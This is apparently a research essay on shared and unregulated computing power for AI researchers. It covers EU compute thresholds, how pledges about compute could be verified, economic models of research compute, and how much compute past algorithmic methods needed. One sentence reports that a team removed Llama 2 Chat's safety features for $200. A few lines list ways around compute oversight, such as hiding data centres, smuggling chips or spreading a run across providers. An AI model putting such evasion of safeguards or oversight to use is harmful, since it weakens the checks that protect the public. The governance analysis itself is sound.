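# Shared and unregulated computing power for AI researchers: its effect on frontier progress, and how pledges about it can be verified

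## What shared and unregulated compute are, and what is promised about them

Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It comes mostly from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which large companies install by the thousand in data centres. Universities and non-profit projects often struggle to pay for enough of them. Some governments therefore give researchers time on public supercomputers, some cloud companies give them credits, and volunteers link their own machines over the internet. These are all forms of shared compute, which is computing power that its owner or funder lets outside researchers use free or below cost, or that many owners pool.

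Shared compute may speed up the development of frontier models, those among the most capable at a given time, or it may do little for them and mainly serve other purposes. A government might promise to supply shared compute, a researcher to use it only for climate science, and a company to keep its training runs below a certain size. Verification means checking such a promise without relying on the word of the party that made it.

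### What researchers do with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment. In development, researchers choose a design, train the model on a large body of data and then improve it, for instance by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Training takes the most compute of these steps. In deployment, people use the finished model. Each answer takes little compute, but when the paper appeared, the total across millions of users already exceeded the compute used in training.

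Final training runs can account for a small part of what a frontier company spends on research compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it is rough because Epoch AI pieced it together from reports of OpenAI's expenses and its own estimates of training costs.

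Users outside the companies need less computing power. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024), a briefing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that most researchers and startups want small clusters of GPUs for development work, with better software and support, and have less use for one enormous machine. This finding comes from interviews with policymakers and experts who design, run or scrutinise public compute programmes, not from a survey of users. Some work on finished models needs very little compute. Sastry and colleagues cite a team that used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model that Meta had made available for download.

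### Counting it

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while hardware capacity is the number of FLOP that a set of chips can do each second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as a yardstick, has a peak of about 990 trillion FLOP/s, or close to 10^15, when it works with 16-bit numbers. An "H100-equivalent" is this much capacity from any type or number of chips.

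In a real training run chips reach only part of their peak, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. With the 30 per cent that Sastry and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s running for 30 days perform

1,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.30 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

That month would cost about $4 million at the same paper's rental price of $5.60 an hour per chip. The paper puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same thousand chips more than two years. Eight H100s, about as many as fit in one server, would perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP in a week.

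The European Commission (2025) includes this hardware-based method in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. The guidelines also allow developers to work from the model's architecture.

### Three senses of "unregulated"

Unregulated compute is compute whose use nobody has to report, submit for review or open to monitoring. Compute can be unregulated for largely unrelated reasons.

The owner might not set any conditions. Public programmes usually do, but often on matters other than what a project trains. Davies and Vipra found that the most common conditions were open publication and the use of particular licences. Research projects can use the supercomputers of EuroHPC, the European Union's joint programme, free of charge if the applicant belongs to an organisation in a participating state and publishes the results. The briefing's summary of these terms includes no limit on how large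 or capable a model the project may train, so the compute is unregulated in that one respect.

The use may also fall below a legal threshold, an amount of compute above which a duty or a ban applies. According to the legal news service Mondaq's summary of the European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model, and that one trained with more than 10^25 carries systemic risk. The provider of a model above the higher threshold must notify the AI Office within two weeks. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that the kind of output a model produces also counts. The week on eight chips uses about one-seventieth of the compute needed to reach the lower threshold. The month on a thousand chips passes that threshold but uses only one-thirteenth of the compute needed to reach the higher one.

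Finally, the compute may lie outside the jurisdiction. According to the legal directory Chambers, the EU's duties apply to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. They therefore don't cover a developer abroad who keeps the model off that market. Rules can also drive people away. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a list of open questions from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anderljung and Carlier (2021) suspected that this effect would be large. They pointed to the social network Parler, which was back online about a month after Amazon's cloud service dropped it. The parallel is loose, since a website is easier to move than a training run on thousands of scarce chips.

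The distinction affects which remedies work. A funder can immediately add conditions to its own grants, but those conditions don't affect a lab abroad, and a lower domestic threshold may not either.

### Supply, use and ceiling pledges

A supply pledge is a promise to make a specified amount of compute available to specified people. One example was the British government's plan for an exascale supercomputer, capable of 10^18 operations a second. It would have cost around £900 million, and Davies and Vipra listed it as cancelled in November 2024.

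A use pledge restricts what the recipient does. India's GPU subsidy programme, worth about $600 million, forbids resale, so a startup cannot take cheap compute and sell it at the market price. A ceiling pledge is a promise not to train models, or run clusters, above a stated size. The clearest examples are proposals, including some for treaties between states. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical "compute caps", in which manufacturers would limit how fast chips can communicate with each other so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large training run. They offer this as an illustration and do not recommend it outright.

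These promises need different evidence to verify. A supply pledge can be checked by counting chips, or hours of use, and comparing the count with the announcement. Checking a ceiling pledge requires the total compute used in each run. Cloud companies already track chip-hours for billing, but if a developer spreads a run over several providers, no single provider can count the total. Use pledges are harder to check. As Sastry and colleagues observe, a chip receives only very low-level instructions, and what those add up to may be private or commercially sensitive. Network traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers, because a cluster that answers users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. This would help somewhat in checking a promise of "no training", but hardly at all in checking a promise of "only climate research".

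### Where the question comes from

Verification was one of the early reasons for giving outsiders compute. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked how anyone outside an AI company could test what the company claims about its systems. Academics had no financial stake in the answer, but they lacked the machines. The group recommended that government funding bodies substantially increase the computing power available to academic researchers, and had four uses in mind:

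- building open-source alternatives to commercial systems
- running copies of commercial models locally to stress-test them, which can turn up faults that remote testing misses
- testing AI with other AI, in automated searches for failures and hidden biases
- repeating a developer's work to see whether its stated compute figures hold up.

Stress tests and replications check what companies have already built. Open-source alternatives are new models, so building them adds developers, which Brundage and colleagues count as a benefit. They note that running a model takes less compute than training it, so an outsider may not need to match the developer's compute, although thorough testing can mean running the model many times. They look to governments more than to companies for this compute, because company programmes depend on how well the business is doing.

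Brundage and colleagues also recommended that at least one AI lab account in great detail for the compute used in a single project. An auditor might then notice that an organisation has more computing power than it reported using, and ask what else it was doing. The same comparison could help to check a ceiling pledge. But Brundage and colleagues saw a problem, which was that compute had no standard way of being counted. Two honest accounts of the same project could therefore disagree. For example, an operation on 8-bit numbers is less demanding on the hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, and when a project starts from somebody else's trained model, it is unclear whether to include the compute used to train that model.

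In the United States the idea took the form of a national research cloud, which John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued for in 2020. The defence authorisation act for 2021 then provided for a task force to study it, and the National Security Commission on AI recommended a similar body. By June 2021 Anderljung and Carlier thought it likely that governments would set up compute funds. In their list they asked what such funds are for, and why researchers should get compute rather than money they could spend on chips, data or staff as they see fit.

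One reason to give academics compute rather than money is that a government buying in bulk pays less. Another is that academics buy too little compute on their own. They may underrate it, or more plausibly their universities create administrative obstacles and their funders would rather pay for graduate students than for millions of dollars of chip time. The counterargument is that academics have different incentives from companies. Companies do compute-heavy research because they want AI in their products and a reputation that attracts talent. Academics' careers depend on citations, and another postdoc may bring in more of them for the same money. Anderljung and Carlier conclude that academics would probably need more than easy access to compute to compete with companies in this kind of research. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists generally favour cash over aid in kind.

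The objection about incentives seems to me the sort that decides the larger question, and it applies to money and compute alike.

 Extra compute will flow into whatever earns citations, which need not be what moves the frontier.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

Many schemes for checking pledges focus on chips, for reasons that Sastry and colleagues set out. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips, heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. In 2023 only about 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can refuse to let others use them, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Published methods are harder to control, since anyone who has downloaded the paper can copy the method, and many people can use it at the same time. In the 1970s, for example, the US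 government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm.

Chips are also quantifiable, in number and performance, in a way that talent is not. Their supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. The paper rates compute "high" on all four properties and does not rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any. These ratings are its authors' judgements, not measurements.

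Regulating AI through compute has considerable limits. Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability, and cheaper hardware lowers the price of that compute. A fixed threshold therefore covers less and less of what it was meant to cover, even as the most capable models keep growing. Specialised models can fall below it from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Slaughter and May report that the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Owners can hide data centres underground or smuggle chips, and finding a data centre does not reveal which models run in it. Close monitoring also threatens privacy and trade secrets, and gives power to whoever does the monitoring.

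These advantages are harder to use with shared compute, because they are all greatest at industrial scale and most research allocations are small. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale compute alone, but they still want oversight of subsidised compute. They think the overwhelming majority of academic and non-profit users will do beneficial work with it, but in other sciences poorly supervised grants have paid for unjustifiably risky research. Anderljung and Carlier record Shahar Avin's suggestion of a sliding scale, similar to what is now called tiered access, in which users with more compute face more checks.

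### Two opposed expectations

The case for expecting shared compute to add to frontier progress is that methods are easy to copy, so one discovered on a borrowed cluster can end up in the largest models. Scarcity may even help. Epoch AI argues that groups short of compute have reason to gamble on unusual methods that could save a lot of it, while a lab with enormous training runs loses more when a gamble fails. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that devised a more efficient attention mechanism (MLA) and a more efficient form of reinforcement learning (GRPO). However, DeepSeek is a company with its own large clusters, so the example is relevant to scarcity but provides little evidence about sharing.

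The opposite view is that shared compute is too scarce, and used too differently, to affect frontier progress. Researchers often need large experiments to learn whether a method that works on a small model will work on a big one, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason labs spend most of their compute on experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The British exascale machine would have cost about 2 per cent of that, though OpenAI's sum also has to cover serving its customers. There is no shortage of chips outside the leading labs, since most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI. But researchers get little of that compute, and much of what they get may go to audits, medical models or climate work that no frontier developer would use.

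No published study appears to have directly measured the effect of shared compute on frontier models, so the evidence has to come from narrower questions: how much compute important methods needed when their inventors first tested them, whether frontier developers adopted methods that outsiders had found on shared machines, and whether those methods would have arrived about as soon without shared compute. The last question is the hardest to answer, because a company may have found the same method and not disclosed it.

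## What economic models predict

Economists and governance researchers have modelled how computing power contributes to AI progress. Their models mostly describe companies that buy their own chips, so applying them to shared compute requires extra assumptions. The models still show roughly how large the effect of shared compute could be and what it depends on.

### Who gains when compute gets cheaper

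Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, as chips and algorithms improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Training turns this budget into performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Together,

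p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which shifts the curve linking spending to performance. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, for large and small spenders alike, which they call the performance effect.

One analysis of who benefits considers three groups: large compute investors trying to advance the frontier, companies that spend a lot without trying to lead, and "compute-limited" actors such as academics and small collaborative projects. Suppose a model gains a new capability once its performance passes a certain level. The large investors reach that level first, followed by the other companies. By the time the compute-limited actors reach it, the large investors have something better. The lead shrinks only if performance hits a ceiling. For example,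 classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing to gain from more compute.

A subsidy limited to researchers resembles the access effect without the performance effect for the largest investors. If a programme pays 90% of the cost of compute, researchers get ten times as much for their own money. Operations per dollar on GPUs used in machine learning have doubled about every two years, so the subsidy is equivalent to about six and a half years of hardware progress for its recipients. Large investors pay the same price as before, unless the programme is big enough to raise chip prices for everyone. The frontier therefore stays where it was, and the recipients may still be far below it.

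Shared compute can still advance the frontier indirectly. If researchers use it to find and publish a better algorithm, f_a improves for the large investors too. The size of this effect depends on who can use whose results. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from each improvement, then drop the assumption because frontier developers had become secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Public programmes often require open publication, so methods probably flow into the companies more easily than out of them. This imbalance helps shared compute affect the frontier, but it also means that outsiders will spend some of their compute rediscovering what the companies already know.

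Pilz and colleagues drew these curves to illustrate the argument, not from data, and make no claim about their slopes. They also start by assuming that everyone's spending stays constant. AI companies increased their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, so a subsidy of fixed size would have shrunk quickly relative to their spending.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models compute subsidies directly, but for developers already racing each other. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely. A very large one makes disaster unlikely, because the recipient is far enough ahead to concentrate on safety. These results concern safety, not speed. The model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the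 race, so it omits one of the main effects a subsidy for researchers might have, which is to create new developers.

### How much faster progress might be

An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses one to connect research compute with the pace of progress:

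dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here F is capability, on a scale from 0, where AI systems automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. K is a lab's total compute, x is the fraction that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level of capability. The exponent ε is the research elasticity. Gan explicitly assumes that it is 1/2, so four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given capability.

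The equation can also be applied to shared compute, though Gan does not do so. Suppose that outside researchers receive compute equal to a fraction c of what frontier labs use for research, that they use it as productively as the labs do, and that all their results reach the frontier. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of (1 + c)^ε. If ε is 1/2, shared compute equal to 1 per cent of the labs' research compute makes progress 0.5 per cent faster (1.01^(1/2) ≈ 1.005), and 10 per cent makes it 4.9 per cent faster.

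| Research elasticity (ε) | Shared compute = 1% of frontier research compute | Shared compute = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25% faster | 2.4% faster |
| 1/2 (Gan's assumption) | 0.5% faster | 4.9% faster |
| 3/4 | 0.75% faster | 7.4% faster |
| 1 | 1% faster | 10% faster |

Outsiders' productivity and the share of their results that reach the frontier matter more than the exponent. If outsiders are half as productive as the labs, and a fifth of their results reach the frontier, a 10 per cent addition of shared compute has the effect of only 1 per cent, and the gain in the speed of progress falls from 4.9 per cent to 0.5. Outsiders could also be more productive than the labs, for instance because they try ideas that the labs neglect. If they were three times as productive and all their results reached the frontier, the same 10 per cent would make progress 14 per cent faster.

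The formula also treats everyone's research as one common effort with diminishing returns. If the outsiders' ideas instead never overlapped with the labs' and returns diminished separately in each group, a group with 1 per cent of the labs' compute would advance at 0.01^(1/2), or 10 per cent, of the labs' pace, which is twenty times the gain in the table. This is an unrealistic upper limit, since the same assumptions imply that a lab could work ten times as fast by splitting into a hundred isolated teams. Still, outsiders with original ideas could contribute far more than their share of compute suggests.

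The gains look modest in calendar time. In Gan's main scenario, three labs move from 0 to 1 on the capability scale in 18 months. Under the original two conditions, an extra 1 per cent of research compute would shorten this by less than two days, and an extra 10 per cent by about 16 days. The 18 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

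A faster pace may also not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard model of innovation in which each advance can make the next one harder to find. Studies of software and of industries from agriculture to semiconductors have found this pattern. When it holds, a lasting increase in research effort puts progress ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but that lead eventually stops growing. AI systems that help with AI research could change this, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on its own.

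They also roughly estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio between their growth rates is about 1. At that ratio, a permanent 10 per cent increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms about 10 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been. That gain is equal to about a month of progress at the frontier, where efficiency triples every year. A 1 per cent increase would be equal to about three days of progress. Research effort includes people as well as chips, so extra compute alone would bring less.

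The size of the reduction depends on how much compute contributes to research. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimises its costs, the elasticity of its research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. This is because if moving a dollar from salaries to chips produced more research, the lab would already have moved it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up all the rest, its elasticity would be about two-thirds, somewhat above Gan's 1/2. The comparison is loose because training costs are not the same as research budgets, and labs do not publish how they divide their research budgets. The rule also fits universities badly, since professors often cannot spend salary grants on compute.

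### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Gan's equation does not represent researchers separately. Yet the effect of a compute subsidy depends on whether good researchers can make up for having few chips by designing experiments more carefully or choosing better ones. If they can, a compute shortage does little harm to university groups, and additional compute would not help them much. If every idea needs a large experiment, the shortage holds them back.

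Economists often describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For research compute K and researchers L, research effort is

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. At 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels.

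For example, suppose a university group has as many researchers as a lab's team but a hundredth of the compute, and both inputs have equal weight. Doubling the group's compute doubles its output if σ is close to 0, raises it by 41 per cent if σ is 1, and raises it by only about 5 per cent if σ is 2.58, the main estimate in one version of the model below.

Two earlier growth models set σ at 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) does so in its main model, then tests the more general form. If scientists were harder to replace with compute than σ = 1 implies, it would be worth investing more in scientists. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats compute as capital and researchers as labour.

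Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, from data on four frontier developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. A lab that can easily substitute compute for researchers should respond by using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore regress compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices and take the slope as their estimate of σ. They have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

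A second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. The idea is that an experiment big enough to be informative in 2016 might be too small for researchers to learn much from it about 2024 models.

| Data | σ, using raw compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
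|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Researchers and compute are strong substitutes in the main estimate with raw compute, but almost perfect complements in the one with near-frontier experiments. The second estimate puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whitfill and Wu say that their checks give qualitatively similar results, but one check of the raw-compute version gives a σ of 0.89, below 1, where the main estimate is above 1.

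The data are also weak on research compute, where it matters most. Only the training compute, headcounts, prices and some of the wages rest on company-level data, and several of these are estimates. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu assume a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests a very different ratio. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In the second version, the same compute figures appear on both sides of the equation and cancel out, so the estimate of σ depends on how headcount moved with prices. I would not rely on either estimate of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive"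 and offer no new estimate. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of staff and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The second version raises a problem for public programmes, even though its estimate is uncertain. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a public cluster big enough for 100 near-frontier experiments this year could run only 20 to 25 next year. Small experiments can offset this if they predict what happens at full size. If a test needs only a thousandth of the frontier's compute, the cluster can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model but do not estimate it.

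### Whether ideas spill over

The worked example assumed that outsiders' results reach the frontier. Economists call it a spillover when one group's research benefits another that did not pay for it. Epoch AI examines spillovers in the opposite direction, asking whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying them. Researchers talk to each other, change jobs, and reconstruct methods from what the leaders have published. Knowing that something works can also persuade others to try it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

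Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would move on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. Training on a stronger model's outputs, often called distillation, probably helps more and may make the gap several times smaller. But it mainly helps followers catch up, so it would do little to help users of shared compute advance the frontier.

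Leading labs can also copy from smaller ones, especially when the smaller labs publish their models. Epoch AI notes that big labs still follow the academic literature and that many researchers move from universities into industry. It sees this as a disadvantage for followers, since the gap stays open when spillovers run in both directions. But it also means that shared compute can help advance the frontier even if the outsiders who use it never catch up. A student who learns to train models on a public cluster may take that skill to a frontier lab, even if the student's own project produced no useful results.

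There is less evidence on how much leaders gain from outsiders. The AlphaFold 2 and o1 cases both show groups following a leader, and Epoch AI does not measure gains in the other direction. It notes that many of the most notable advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders may have little to offer, or they may have lacked the compute to make such discoveries. These explanations have opposite implications for a subsidy, and the list of discoveries is not enough to determine which is correct.

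Spillovers could in theory also slow the frontier. Gan shows that if every lab published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. In the main scenario, the labs would then cut capability research from 50 per cent of their compute to 0.06 per cent, and the 18 months would become 69. This result does not carry over to shared compute because, although outsiders' published work reaches all the labs, each lab can still keep its own discoveries private and use them to race.

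The remaining obstacle is size. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for pretraining (the main training run) have cut compute needs by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for frontier ones. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 8 for small models and 98 for frontier ones. A method might therefore look unimpressive on a borrowed cluster and still be very valuable to a large lab, if the lab tested it. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the difference may also exist because the field looked for methods suited to large models, which it expected to keep building. Researchers with only small clusters have less reason to look for such methods, and what they find may be most useful to others with small clusters.

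## What experiments and reconstructions show about the compute that new methods need

A shared cluster can advance the frontier through new methods only if it has enough compute for its users to find them. Researchers have studied this requirement in two ways. Some reconstruct from published papers how much compute the inventors of successful methods used. Others train small models with and without a method and measure the difference.

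### The compute behind 36 methods

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining methods from two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Both were among the most capable open models when they appeared, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, chose methods that the developers had used in these models or their predecessors, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

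For each method he went back to the paper that introduced it. He estimated the FLOP needed to train every model in that paper, including those trained only for comparison, and added them up. He took the hardware capacity from the number and type of chips, and some figures came from the inventors themselves. A selection from his list, with capacity converted to H100-equivalents, gives an idea of the range:

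| Method | Purpose | Inventors | Total FLOP | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | Academic | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the model's weights during training | Academic | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | Industry | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention by moving less data | Academic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
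| Context parallelism | Spreads long texts over many chips | Academic | 9.7 × 10^20 | 400 |
| ZeRO | Spreads the model's training data structures over many chips | Industry | Negligible | 50 |
| FP8-LM | Trains with 8-bit numbers | Industry | 1.1 × 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | Saves memory in attention | Industry | 1.6 × 10^23 | Unknown |

The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models, but its inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100 chips. A single H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak speed could repeat all those training runs in about a day and a half.

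Nine of the 36 methods used negligible FLOP. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. But many needed a lot of chips at once, because they were designed to coordinate large clusters. One was tested on a cluster equivalent to about 480 H100s. A researcher with a single server could not have tested it at that scale, no matter how long they could use the server.

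Barnett then considered two limits on compute. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out about half of the methods, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The hardware result also suggests that a group with shared access to one eight-H100 server could have found about half of the methods.

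The hardware result is weaker than it looks, because Barnett's table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 methods. Twelve of the other 13 used more than 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, and nine would have taken eight H100s most of a year or longer. If all 13 needed more than eight H100s, the share within the cap would fall from about 60 per cent to under 40 per cent.

Academics invented seven of the methods, and five of those seven fit under both caps. This shows that university research is used in large models, but it also weakens the case for subsidies. At the rental price that Sastry and colleagues used, the experiments in the FlashAttention paper would cost roughly $3,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. Shared compute would make more difference to methods like FP8-LM or MLA, whose experiments would cost $500,000 or more at that price. Barnett recorded who did the research but not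 who owned the machines, so we can't tell from his list how many methods were developed on shared compute.

### How quickly the requirements grow

Excluding methods with negligible FLOP, Barnett found that the compute used to develop a method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year, so the inventors were also spending more.

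If these trends continued to 2028, the median method would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s and, if its compute were not negligible, a total of 10^24 FLOP. Such a cluster would take about 39 days to do that much computation, which would cost a little over $5 million at the same rental price. The total would still be 10 to 100 times less compute than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

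These trends describe the compute that inventors used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett found that researchers with bigger clusters ran bigger experiments, and he notes that they could probably have used less compute.

Even so, his growth rate helps in judging how long a public cluster stays relevant. If the compute needed for an informative experiment grew by his factor of 2.53 a year, a cluster that could run 100 such experiments this year could run about 40 next year. If it grew as fast as the compute for frontier training runs, the cluster could run only 20 to 25. Even at the slower rate, the cluster would need replacing or expanding within a few years.

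### Methods whose benefit depends on scale

A count of methods gives each one equal weight. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) that the most valuable ones depend on having a lot of compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it brings a similar benefit at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if it helps a great deal at large scale but brings little benefit, or even makes the model worse, at small scale.

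They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C_b / C_e,

where C_b is the compute that the old method needs to reach some level of performance and C_e is the compute that the new one needs. A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much.

The XLab team sorted seven methods by reading the literature, and estimated most of the gains from the papers that introduced the methods. Then they tested five of them on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size nanoGPT needs to finish training. For each method, they compared how many steps a model needed with and without it to reach the same error on text the model had not seen.

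| Method | Class | Gain from the literature | Measured gain, 50M parameters | Measured gain, 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each word) | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when generating text) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
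| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (steadies training) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention scores about 1 because it saves time rather than FLOP. It cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

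These runs only weakly support the classification. The two compute-dependent methods went from harmful in the smaller model to roughly neutral in the larger one, but neither was useful at either size. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell by almost half in the larger model, although it should have stayed about the same. The two sizes are also too close together to establish a trend in either case.

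The large gains all come from the literature, where some of the comparisons are rough. The 11-fold gain for mixture of experts comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million for a Llama model of similar ability. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that the models also used different chips and differed in other methods.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same work, which he co-wrote. He suggests that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of past cumulative gains, but gives no calculation. He also writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute "to develop and validate", which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's figures for the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues are more careful. They say that their classes describe where a method brings its greatest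 benefit, and that researchers may often discover compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

This difference matters for shared compute because outsiders will probably abandon a method that looks useless on a small machine, even if it could greatly help a frontier lab. Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can run experiments near the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments in the leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers can get.

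### How the transformer's advantage grows

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested directly whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but nobody had clearly explained which methods were responsible.

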